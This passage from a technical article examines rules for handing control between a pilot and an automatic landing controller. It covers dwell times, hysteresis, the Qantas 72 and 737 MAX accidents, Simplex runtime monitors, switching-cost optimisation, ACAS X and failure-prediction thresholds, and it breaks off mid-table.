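The pilot's turns now last just over five seconds, because a high score usually arrives as soon as the timer expires. The controller's turns last about 5.5 seconds, because a low score takes a little longer to arrive. That makes about 11 switches a minute, down from 160 without the timer. The pilot's turns are close to the six seconds needed for an average takeover and a short correction.

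However, the pilot's share of control rises from 16% to nearly half. A single low score now gives the pilot control for five seconds instead of about a tenth of a second. Applying the dwell time only to the pilot's turns would raise the share to 89%, because the controller would still lose control after about 0.6 seconds.

The two timers work much better together. If the controller requires five low scores to hand over and the pilot then keeps control for five seconds, false handovers come about 20 minutes apart and take up less than 1% of the time. These figures again assume independent noise.

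A dwell time should restrict only automatic transfers of control. A pilot who sees a truck on the runway must be able to take control at once, even if the automatic controller regained it a second ago.

### Qantas flight 72

A timer also needs a safe rule for when it expires. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces this to a gap in how the computers handled faulty data.

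The A330 had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the computers lower the nose when the angle gets too high. They normally used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2, and compared all three units 25 times a second. The full report by the ATSB describes two timers that protected this calculation:

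- If one unit differed too much from the middle reading for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. This was a confirmation delay.
- As soon as unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much, the computers stopped using new readings and held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. This worked like a dwell time.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without checking them against unit 3. They also suspended the limit on how fast the value could change for that one sample.

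Unit 1 began sending brief false readings, or spikes, about two minutes before the first dive. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took manual control. Most spikes did no harm, but one started the 1.2-second hold and ended too soon for the computers to reject unit 1, and another was present when the hold expired. Unit 1 was then reading 50.6 degrees and unit 2 a correct 2.3, so the computers used the average, about 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down.

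In simulations, Airbus reproduced the recorded movement by letting the second spike continue for about 0.4 seconds after the hold. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

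At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. Nobody died, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The A330 could also switch computers when it detected a fault, after a confirmation delay. During the first dive, two channels inside the main computer disagreed for long enough to trigger a switch, and within a few seconds a second computer and then a third took over as the main computer. Switching didn't prevent the second dive, because the replacement used the same rule for angle of attack and received the same spikes.

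Airbus limited the hold to 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. The computers therefore had to take a fresh reading before they could start another hold. The hold was a late addition, made after a 1991 test flight on which the earlier software rejected a correct sensor. The new version handled almost every pattern of bad data, and flight 72 was the only known failure of this kind in over 28 million flight hours.

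Below 500 feet, the stall protection had a longer confirmation delay and acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds. The ATSB concluded that repeated spikes could not trigger it there, because the computers would reject any unit whose spike lasted more than one second.

After the accident, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added more comparisons between the three units. If a unit's readings oscillate, the new software also ignores that unit for the rest of the flight. This lets it catch a fault made up of many spikes that are each too short to trigger the one-second test.

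The accident was a failure of signal filtering, since the timer determined which measurement the computers used, not whether the pilot or the machine had authority. But a dwell time on handovers can have the same weakness. In the landing example, the first score after the five-second timer expires can change who is flying, however good the scores were while the timer was running. One remedy is to keep counting low scores during the dwell time and to require five in a row at the end before a handover. A lasting failure then triggers a handover as soon as the timer expires, but a single bad score does not.

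### The 737 MAX trim system

Sometimes a timer only determines how often a pilot and an automatic system override each other. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading was too high. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again about five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still too high.

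On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor kept reading too high. AirInsight describes how the captain kept commanding the nose up against the automated system while the co-pilot tried to work out what was wrong. The co-pilot then took control, and within seconds the plane began its final dive, which killed all 189 people on board.

An erroneous reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the crew found it increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to oppose the system.

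The pause gave the pilots time to act, so this was not chatter. But the pause did not correct the false reading, and the software started again no matter how often the pilots had reversed it. If a pilot undoes only part of each nose-down movement, the rest adds up from one cycle to the next. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high.

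MCAS moved the tail while the pilots were still flying, so its activations were not handovers or returns of control. But a deferral rule could produce a similar conflict. With a five-second dwell time, a controller that had high confidence but had failed to detect a truck on the runway would regain control five seconds after each override and steer toward the truck again.

### Holding a failing controller in place

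The main objection to a fixed dwell time is that the party in control may start to fail while the timer is running. Hespanha and colleagues preferred hysteresis for this reason. They warn that the active controller's performance can become unacceptable before the next switch is allowed, and that in some nonlinear systems the state can grow without limit in a finite time, so even a short wait could be too long.

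The drifting controller from the earlier example shows the danger. It had a single threshold at 5 metres and no timer, and it let the aircraft stray 6 metres from the centreline.

With a five-second dwell time added after every switch, the aircraft drifts out 1 metre while the pilot takes over, and the pilot then steers it back 3 metres. Each of the pilot's turns therefore brings it 2 metres closer to the centreline. The controller must then keep control for five seconds, during which the aircraft drifts out 2.5 metres, so each ten-second cycle ends half a metre further out than the last. After 50 seconds, the aircraft is straying 8.5 metres from the centreline. It gets no worse after that, because the pilot keeps control until the aircraft is back within 5 metres.

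If the dwell time applies only to the pilot, the growth disappears. The pilot brings the aircraft back to 3 metres, the controller lets it drift out to 5, and the pilot takes over again. The aircraft never strays more than 6 metres, although authority still changes about 13 times a minute. In this example, all the harm comes from the controller's dwell time. Without that dwell time, however, a noisy score could trigger an immediate handover, so the rule would need a confirmation delay.

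### Predicting how long to wait

De Priester and Sanfelice calculate a new dwell time at every switch instead of using a fixed one. Their method chooses between several policies. It needs a model of how the system moves and a value for each policy, which is a learned estimate of the total future reward from following it.

When the rule switches to policy A, it uses the model to simulate what will happen if A stays in control. It then looks for the first moment at which another policy would be clearly better. Write V_A(η) for A's value in the state predicted η seconds ahead, and V_B(η) for the highest value among the other policies in that same state. The dwell time is the smallest η for which

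(V_B(η) − V_A(η))/(|V_A(η)| + ε) ≥ μ.

With a margin μ of 0.1, for example, the alternative must be better by at least 10% of the size of A's value. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If no alternative becomes that much better within a maximum time, the rule uses that maximum as the dwell time. Once the timer expires, the rule switches as soon as another policy has a higher value.

In the two-target example, where an alternating error of 0.3 trapped an object between −1 and 1, the maximum dwell time was 0.5 seconds. Suppose the object starts at 0.02 and the error makes the rule choose the left-hand policy. The object gets steadily closer to that policy's target, so the model predicts no reason to switch and the dwell time is the full 0.5 seconds. By then the object has reached about −0.38, where an error of 0.3 can no longer move the measured position across the middle, so the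 object continues to −1.

De Priester and Sanfelice advise making the maximum long enough for the system to move further than the measurement error. With an error of 0.3 and a top speed of one unit a second, that means more than 0.3 seconds. The margin μ should also exceed the largest proportional change in value that the error could cause. A longer maximum requires more computing and, if μ is also high, can keep a worse policy in control for longer.

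They prove that the method still brings the system to one of the targets and that small, bounded measurement errors can't make it chatter. The proof has several conditions:

- The system's motion and the policies must respond smoothly to changes in the state.
- Each policy must reach its own target from every starting point if it stays in control.
- Each policy's value must be highest at its own target and fall steadily with distance from it.

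The last condition is strict, and it probably fails in the researchers' four-target simulation, where the reward has local peaks and dips. Even so, with an alternating error of 0.1, the predictive timer brought the object to a target from every starting point tested. A fixed timer of 0.5 seconds, the same as the predictive timer's maximum, worked from most starting points, but the object could get trapped in two places. A fixed dwell time can therefore slow the switching without ensuring that the system reaches a target.

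The guarantee is less useful for a handover to a pilot, because the minimum time it ensures between switches is positive but could be far shorter than a pilot needs. The method also assumes that every policy can act immediately, and a designer would need a model of the pilot to estimate the value of handing over.

More importantly, the rule sets the dwell time at the moment of the switch and does not revise it afterward. It can allow for a decline that the model predicts, such as an aircraft approaching a region where the controller is known to perform badly. But the timer still runs to the end if a sensor fails a tenth of a second after the switch, or if the model leaves out the fault that makes the controller drift. This may be tolerable with a maximum of half a second, but a pilot needs each turn in control to last five or six seconds.

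### Overrides that break the timer

Another option is to let a separate safety check end the dwell time early when there is immediate danger. The dwell time still applies in full when there are only ordinary doubts about the controller.

Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is built around such a check. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple backup that engineers have analysed thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the backup could still recover from whatever happens next. *Runtime assurance* is the broader name for designs in which a trusted monitor can replace an untrusted controller during operation.

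Engineers often define the region from which the backup can recover using an energy function V(x), like those used to prove stability. They find a limit c such that, from any state with V(x) ≤ c, the backup keeps the system safe and brings it back towards the target. At each step, the monitor calculates the worst state that one more action by the complex controller could produce. If V might exceed c in that state, the backup takes over immediately, regardless of the timer.

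Control returns more slowly. The monitor might wait until V has fallen to half of c and the backup has been in control for several seconds. This minimum time prevents the override from causing rapid switching, even though the override acts without delay.

In the drifting example, suppose the five-second dwell time applies to both parties, but an override gives the pilot control whenever the aircraft is 6 metres from the centreline. The pilot still needs two seconds to take over, so the aircraft strays up to 7 metres instead of 8.5.

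An override needs a wide enough margin that noise rarely triggers it. A second confidence threshold at 0.60 would be five standard deviations below the average score, and independent noise would cross it about once in four days of continuous flight. But the confidence score may stay high even when the controller has missed a truck on the runway. Measurements such as distance from the centreline, height and speed are therefore a better basis for an override, as long as they come from sensors that don't share the controller's faults.

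### When the backup is a pilot

Switching to the backup quickly and back slowly works well in Simplex because the backup is another program, which has been tracking the aircraft's state all along and can send a sound command at the next step. If the monitor switches too early, the aircraft only flies less efficiently for a while, so engineers can let the monitor err on the side of switching early.

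A pilot who has been monitoring instruments can't take over in a tenth of a second. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that crews would deal correctly with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds, which Indonesian investigators found to be wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Three seconds is longer than the average takeover in the driving studies, but those drivers usually had an alert and a fairly clear task, while the Lion Air crew had several alarms and a fault they did not understand.

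The takeover time shrinks the region from which recovery is possible. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline and a fault pushes it sideways at 2 metres a second. An automatic backup could wait until the aircraft was almost 10 metres out. A pilot who takes 2.7 seconds to act must receive control by 4.6 metres, because the aircraft drifts another 5.4 metres in that time. The ordinary confidence threshold would trigger a handover at 5 metres, which is too late. If the pilot takes 5.9 seconds, the aircraft drifts nearly 12 metres, and even a handover on the centreline would come too late.

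The monitor would therefore have to predict trouble several seconds ahead instead of one step ahead. Longer-range predictions are less certain, so more of the handovers would be false alarms. Each false alarm would take several seconds of the pilot's time and could replace a controller that was flying well with a pilot who was not ready. A confirmation delay would reduce the false alarms but use up some of the time the pilot needs.

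An automatic backup could cover this gap. It would take over from the learned controller at once and hold the aircraft steady, or begin climbing away from the runway, while an alert gave the pilot time to prepare. The pilot would gain control only after making a deliberate input. The alert could also come early, for instance after two low scores, because a false alert does less harm if it doesn't change who is flying.

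The dwell time should then start at the pilot's first deliberate input, not at the alert. If a five-second timer started at the alert, a pilot who took 2.7 seconds to respond would fly for only 2.3 seconds before the controller could take back control. If the pilot took six seconds, the controller could take back control before the pilot had responded.

A slow return also depends on the backup flying well. Engineers can test a simple program from every state in its recovery region, but they can't test a pilot who has just been startled by an alarm in the same way. A dwell time can keep either a failing controller or a struggling pilot in charge, so the pilot needs a way to give control to an automatic backup before the timer expires.

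## Handover rules derived from the cost of switching

Designers usually set thresholds and timers by judgement or trial and error. They can instead assign a penalty to every change of authority, add it to the penalties for poor flight, and calculate the rule with the lowest expected total. The penalty for a change of authority, called the *switching cost*, represents the time and effort of a takeover and any disturbance to the aircraft. The calculation produces a hysteresis band even if the designer never planned one.

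### How a price creates a band

In the landing example, the pilot is the better choice for a single decision when the score s is below 0.80. Handing over then reduces the expected loss by 0.80 − s per step. Suppose each switch adds a loss of 1, the same as one error, and the score will probably stay the same for about 20 steps.

At a score of 0.77, a handover would save 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the switching cost of 1, so the controller should keep control. If the pilot is already flying at 0.77, a return would lose 0.6 and also incur the switching cost of 1, so the pilot should keep control. The best choice depends on who has control now, even when the aircraft is in the same state. A handover is worthwhile only below 0.75, and a return only above 0.85.

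The general argument is just as short. Let Q_M(x) be the expected cost from now on if the machine acts at this step, and Q_H(x) the expected cost if the human does. Both assume the best possible decisions afterwards, and neither includes the price of a switch at this step. The human's advantage is

D(x) = Q_M(x) − Q_H(x).

If a handover costs k_H and a return costs k_M, the best rule is:

- While the machine has authority, hand over when D(x) > k_H.
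- While the human has authority, return control when D(x) < −k_M.

Between −k_M and k_H, authority stays where it is. If both prices are zero, the band disappears and a single threshold remains.

The band on the score also depends on how long an advantage lasts. If the score were likely to hold for only five steps, a handover would have to save 0.20 per step to offset the switching cost of 1, and the threshold would drop to 0.60. If the noise is independent from step to step, a low score does not help predict the next step. A handover could then save at most 0.80, so it would never offset the switching cost.

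A penalty of k per switch also limits the average number of switches. Leaving the controller in charge for the whole approach has an expected loss of 600 × 0.15 = 90. The best rule's expected loss, including penalties, cannot exceed 90, so it switches at most 90/k times on average. With a penalty of 20, that is at most 4.5 switches per approach on average. But the penalty sets no minimum time between switches, so two could still occur in neighbouring steps.

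### A model with three costs

To use this rule, a designer has to calculate Q_M and Q_H. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, describe a way to do so. Their model has two layers. The switching rule first chooses who acts, and that party then chooses an action, which changes the state. Each step can incur three costs:

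- The environment cost, c_e(s, a), is the cost of taking action a in state s. (Here s is the state of the vehicle, not the confidence score.)
- The control cost, c_c(d), is a charge for letting party d act.
- The switching cost, c_x(d′, d), is a charge for changing from party d to party d′. It is normally zero if d′ and d are the same.

Write v(t, s, d) for the lowest expected cost from step t onwards when party d had control at the previous step. It satisfies

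v(t, s, d) = min over d′ of { c_x(d′, d) + c_c(d′) + E[c_e(s, a) + v(t + 1, s′, d′)] }.

The expectation E is over the action a that party d′ might take and the state s′ that might follow. Everything in the braces except c_x is the Q of the general argument. The calculation, known as *dynamic programming*, starts at the last step, after which there are no more costs, and works backwards to the first. The previous party d appears in v because the switching cost depends on d.

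Working backwards also makes the thresholds change over time. Near the end of an episode, few steps remain for the benefit of a switch to outweigh its penalty, so the band widens. With half a second left in the landing example, the handover threshold would again be 0.60, however long the score was likely to hold. A designer would therefore need to add a penalty for a bad touchdown, because otherwise the calculation would give the last half-second almost no weight.

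An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), begins with the case where the human's behaviour is known. When that behaviour is unknown, the 2022 algorithm estimates it from observed actions, and also estimates the behaviour of the machine and the environment. Before each episode, the algorithm finds the rule with the lowest cost under the most favourable estimates that still fit the data. It uses that rule for the episode, then updates the estimates. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the total extra cost, compared with the best possible rule, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

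They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road. The car moves forward one row at each of ten steps, and whoever has control steers left, right or straight on. Driving over grass has a cost of 2, hitting a stone 4 and hitting another car 10. The machine had trained on runs that started without traffic. The simulated human estimates the cost of the three cells ahead, with random errors, and steers toward the one with the lowest estimate. As a result, the human is generally more reliable in heavy traffic and the machine in light traffic.

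With a cost of 0.2 for each step of human control and 0.1 for each switch, the algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and the human as traffic increased. With both costs at zero, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic. Because both costs changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the switching cost. The switching cost was only a hundredth of the cost of hitting a car, so it would have prevented only switches with very small benefits.

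### Thresholds when the human can override

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* presents Flip-Team, a method that assigns costs to agreed handovers and overrides. At every step, each party either stays idle or requests a change of control. A request costs the human h and the machine a. An agreed handover always succeeds, and a lone override succeeds with probability p.

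D is again the machine's expected future cost minus the human's. The table gives the expected cost of each pair of actions while the machine has control, relative to the cost when both stay idle. The last column uses h = 2, a = 1 and p = 0.5.

| Human | Machine | Cost compared with both staying idle | With the example values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | Stays idle | 0 | 0 |
| Stays idle | Asks for a handover | a | 1 |
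| Overrides | Stays idle | h − pD | 2 − 0.5D |
| Takes over | Asks for a handover | h + a − D | 3 − D |

The best pair is the one with the lowest cost. An agreed handover has a lower cost than staying idle once D exceeds 3. An override has a lower cost than staying idle only once D exceeds 4, where an agreed handover has a lower cost than either, so the human should never override alone.

A return requires both parties to ask for it, so its cost relative to staying idle is h + a + D, and it is worthwhile when D is below −3. Authority therefore stays with its current holder until the other party's advantage exceeds 3.

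If overrides succeed more often, the band narrows. With p = 0.8, an override is worthwhile once D exceeds 2/0.8 = 2.5, and an agreed handover becomes better than an override only above 5. In general, the handover threshold is the smaller of h + a and h/p.

The published theorem gives a different answer. As the paper explains it, the machine keeps control whenever D is below h/p, which is 4 in the example. At D = 3.5, that rule would leave the machine in control even though an agreed handover would cost 0.5 less. The theorem's formula can also be read to mean that the machine keeps control only if D is at most a/(1 − p), which is 2 in the example. At D = 2.5, the parties would then incur a cost of 3 for a handover worth only 2.5.

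Neither reading gives 3, because the proof in *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) compares staying idle with an override, and an override with an agreed handover, but never staying idle with an agreed handover. The omission matters only when p is below h/(h + a), which is two-thirds in the example. Above that value, h/p is the correct threshold for a handover. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating all four costs and choosing the lowest.

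### The quadrotor and lane-keeping tests

Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to descend to a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the machine, but at a higher cost. The table gives averages over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Method | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
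| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Single threshold on the error | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's alone and 11% lower than the machine's alone. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which contradict the paper's table.

The single threshold switched control about half as often as Flip-Team, so chatter does not explain its poor performance. It gave the human control when the error was large and took it back when the error was small, regardless of what either party would do next. The test therefore supports looking ahead, but it does not show that penalizing switches reduces rapid switching.

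The theorem's error could also have affected the results. With prices of 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the machine, the theorem is reliable only when p is at least 0.6, but Banik and Hovakimyan set p to 0.3 for the first nine steps and 0.4 for the last eight. They report that under the best policy the human overrides alone early in the descent, but the four costs rule this out when p is 0.3.

The descent lasts three seconds, barely longer than the average takeover in the driving studies, yet the simulated human takes over within one step. The switching costs also grow with the square of the error, so a switch close to the target has almost no switching cost. This simplifies the mathematics because the error cancels out of many comparisons. But a pilot needs time to take over even when the aircraft is exactly on course, and a rule with these costs would do little to prevent chatter near the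 target.

In a second simulation, a car travelling at 15 metres a second had to stay in the centre of its lane. Banik and Hovakimyan compared policies by an upper limit on the cost from any starting position. Flip-Team's limit was 219.8 when the machine started in control, compared with 222.5 for the human alone and 270.2 for the machine alone. Letting the human drive throughout therefore gave nearly all of the improvement over the machine. A policy based on fixed intervals of ten steps had a limit of 230.2, which was worse than the human alone.

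### When never switching is best

A high enough switching cost can remove one or both thresholds. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (Xia and Yao, 2026) gives the exact conditions for this when a noisy quantity drifts back towards a typical level. The paper's example is a company's goodwill with its customers. An intensive advertising campaign raises the level goodwill drifts towards, but costs more to run than an ordinary one. Changing campaigns has a fixed cost in each direction.

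Between switches, goodwill X follows

dX = θ(μ − X)dt + σdB.

μ is the level set by the current campaign, θ is how fast goodwill moves towards μ, and σdB is random noise. Revenue is rX when X is positive and zero otherwise.

The answer depends on J(x), the long-run profit from always running the intensive campaign minus the profit from always running the ordinary one, starting from goodwill x. If the intensive campaign costs an extra c per month, future profits are discounted at a rate β, and the two campaigns' levels differ by Δ, then J rises with x from −c/β towards

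rθΔ/(β(β + θ)) − c/β.

With r = θ = Δ = 1, c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, J ranges from −5 to about 4.1. The table shows what Xia and Yao's conditions give for three switching costs, each the same in both directions.

| Price of each switch | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | Start the intensive campaign above one threshold and stop it below a lower one |
| 4.5 | Stop the intensive campaign below a threshold, and never start it |
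| 6 | Never switch |

Two thresholds are best only if a switch in each direction could gain more than it costs. If a switch costs 4.5, stopping the campaign can be worthwhile because it can gain up to 5, but starting it cannot because it can gain at most 4.1. If a switch costs 6, neither is worthwhile.

Xia and Yao also show that, in the one-way case, the company should continue the intensive campaign for a while past the point where a permanent change would break even, because goodwill may recover by chance and make the switch unnecessary. The same reasoning suggests that the landing thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85, which come from a break-even calculation, may be too close together.

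The numbers do not transfer to an aircraft. A company uses its more expensive option when goodwill is high, whereas a pilot should usually take over when the controller is doing badly. The model also assumes that the process continues forever and that the company can measure goodwill exactly, but a landing approach lasts a minute and its confidence score contains errors.

### Deferring now or one step later

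Looking ahead can improve deferral even without a penalty for switching. The method Joshi and colleagues developed for medical treatment compares two plans at each step. Either the expert acts now, or the machine acts now and the expert can take over at the next step at the earliest. Both plans use the same deferral rule from then on, so the comparison measures the effect of waiting one step.

The method subtracts a fixed cost c from the value of the first plan. It then compares the plans under each of many plausible models of how patients respond, all fitted to past records. If deferring now has the higher value in a large enough share of the models, the machine defers. This lets it call on the expert while there is still time to avoid a bad outcome.

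Joshi and colleagues tested the method on an invented eight-state task, a diabetes simulator, and two problems based on the records of 32,960 patients with HIV. The "experts" were treatment policies estimated from data or taken from guidelines and clinical advice, not doctors making decisions during the tests. The table compares the method with a version based only on the immediate outcome. Higher values are better, and all values exclude the cost of deferring.

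| Task | Machine alone | Expert alone | Immediate outcome only | Looking ahead | Steps deferred when looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented task | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first problem | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, second problem | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 8.75 | 46% |

Looking ahead made a large difference in three of the four tasks but almost none in the diabetes simulator, where treatment effects appear quickly. In the first HIV problem, the advantage over the expert alone was within the margin of error. Mozannar and Sontag's method, which treats every step as a separate case, scored −15.16 on the diabetes task and deferred in only 1% of steps.

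The method looks ahead but does not produce a hysteresis band, because it applies a penalty c for every step on which the expert acts, and its rule does not depend on who acted last. Ten steps of expert control add a penalty of 10c whether they come in one block or alternate with the machine's. This is reasonable when the steps are months apart, as in HIV treatment. For an aircraft, a designer would have to include who is currently in control in the state and penalize each change of control, as Balazadeh and colleagues do.

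### Pricing changes of advice in ACAS X

Aviation engineers have applied the same mathematics to collision warnings. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), these instructions, called resolution advisories, typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout, so a new advisory doesn't transfer control. However, an advisory that flips between "climb" and "descend" would be as useless to a pilot as control that switches rapidly back and forth.

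*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a system that assigns a very large cost to a near collision, a small cost to issuing an advisory, and an extra cost to reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. Dynamic programming uses these costs to compute a table of the best advisory for each situation, and the aircraft checks the table once a second.

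The table's output has to depend on the advisory already in force, for the same reason that a handover rule has to depend on who has control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists the previous advisory among the state variables, along with the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time until they would meet. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the previous advisory as one of seven variables in the version for unmanned aircraft.

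The calculated table also sometimes delays the advisory when two aircraft are at nearly the same height. Small random movements will determine which ends up higher, so an early choice might be wrong and need reversing. The delay surprised many of the engineers who had worked for years on the older system, TCAS, whose hand-written rules do not include it.

Unlike a ban, a finite penalty for switching allows a reversal whenever the danger is large enough. The difference mattered over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended on an air traffic controller's instructions, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the accident, but the TCAS logic did not allow it.

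In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. These gains came from the whole redesign, so they do not measure the effect of penalizing reversals. But ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. The model used to compute its table did not include these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose, so a rule that was optimal in the model could still produce nuisance alerts there.

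### Setting the price

ACAS X's designers chose a cost for reversing an advisory rather than measuring the burden a reversal places on a pilot. Slides from the Federal Aviation Administration describe a cycle in which analysts choose initial costs, a program searches for better settings, and the analysts review the results and revise the costs. Among other settings, they could change the costs of reversing and strengthening an advisory. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe later tuning to make the system's behaviour suitable for everyday operations.

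The costs were therefore chosen partly to produce behaviour that experts found acceptable. Designers of a handover rule would probably have to do the same. Experiments can measure takeover time in seconds, but a designer must still decide how many seconds of a pilot's attention are worth one metre of distance from the centreline. In the landing example, doubling the switching cost from 1 to 2 moves the thresholds from 0.75 and 0.85 to 0.70 and 0.90. Setting a switching cost still requires judgement, but it applies that judgement consistently to every state, which is hard to do by setting each threshold separately.

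A fixed penalty for switching may also be too simple, since takeover time varies with practice and distraction. If the penalty depends on practice and distraction, the calculation must track them too.

Setting the switching cost correctly does not protect against errors in the score either. The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 are based on a score that holds for about 20 steps. If the noise is independent from step to step, they still produce about 26 switches a minute. The dynamic-programming calculations above all treat the state as known, so the switching cost covers only the burden of switching. If the comparison between the two parties is noisy, the designer also needs smoothing, a wider band or a timer.

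### Predicting the human

The calculation requires a model of what the human would do in each state. Balazadeh and colleagues' algorithm can learn this, but slowly. Their sample routes show the learned pattern after about 3,000 episodes, and the longest runs had 20,000. No pilot could fly that many approaches to train one controller. When the algorithm shared what it had learned about the road across ten simulated drivers, the total extra cost was substantially lower than with a standard learning method that could not share it. But the algorithm still had to learn each driver's behaviour separately.

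Flip-Team has another unknown, p. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* defines p as how likely the human is to use the override, and suggests estimating it from past interventions. The companion paper defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds. These two probabilities could differ widely. If a pilot rarely intervenes but always succeeds, using the first definition would make the calculated benefit of an override far too small. Both papers set p by hand, and neither includes tests with people.

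The basic models also assume that the human acts the same however often control changes. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that their theory still works if behaviour depends on who had control at the previous step. The algorithm could then learn that a pilot's first step after a handover is worse than later ones. But a step in the landing example lasts only a tenth of a second, and the drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

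A more realistic model would record how long the pilot has had control. At ten steps a second, tracking the first 40 seconds would divide each state in which the pilot has control into as many as 400. The algorithm would then need examples of the pilot's behaviour at each stage of recovery, including after the rapid series of handovers that a good rule is meant to prevent.

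## Handing over for the rest of an episode

All the rules so far let the controller take control back automatically during the same approach. With a *latch*, the pilot keeps control after a handover until the episode ends, unless the pilot chooses to give it back.

A switching rule can hold its choice for one step, one stage of the task or the rest of the episode. The landing controller with a single threshold holds its choice for one step, which is a tenth of a second. A stage is a part of the task with its own goal, such as lining up with the runway. A latch holds its choice for the rest of the episode. Holding a choice for longer means fewer switches, but it also makes each wrong choice last longer.

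### At most one handover

An episode with a latch contains at most one automatic handover and no automatic return, so chatter can't occur, whatever its cause. The drifting controller, which undid each of the pilot's corrections, doesn't regain control. The pilot receives the aircraft at 5 metres, starts correcting at 6 and reaches the centreline six seconds later. If the controller and the pilot were lining up with different runways, the aircraft flies to the pilot's runway.

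The difficulty then is choosing when to make that one handover. If it comes too early, the pilot does work the controller would have done well, and if it comes too late, the pilot may be unable to save the approach. With a latch on the single threshold of 0.80, independent noise would trigger the handover after 0.6 seconds on average, and the pilot would fly almost the whole approach unnecessarily.

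### How small error rates add up

Suppose a better monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance of no false alarm in the 600 steps of a one-minute approach is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 0.55, so about 45% of these approaches contain a false handover. For two-minute approaches, the figure is 70%. To keep the figure at 5% for one-minute approaches, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 11,700.

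A latch spoils fewer approaches if false alarms cluster. If they come in runs of ten steps, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% of steps still averages 0.6 false steps per approach, but only about 6% of approaches contain any. A designer therefore can't use the per-step error rate alone to work out how many approaches a latch would spoil.

The remedy is to count false alarms over whole runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this for FIPER, a robot monitor whose scores rise when failure is likely. In the simplest version, engineers record a set of successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceed it.

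Suppose the threshold is the 46th smallest of the maximum scores from 50 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and five of those places lie above the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is therefore 5/51, or just under 10%, even if neighbouring scores are strongly correlated. This method is a form of *conformal prediction*. With ten successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is one in 11, and guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes 99 runs.

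Failure scores often change in a regular way during a task, so a threshold that varies with time can detect more failures. Römer and colleagues keep the guarantee by building a band around the average score, wide enough that the required share of successful runs stays inside it from start to finish. Setting a separate 90% threshold for each moment would lose the guarantee, because a new run has another chance to cross at every moment.

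The table compares the three kinds of threshold, averaged over five robot tasks and over nominal false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
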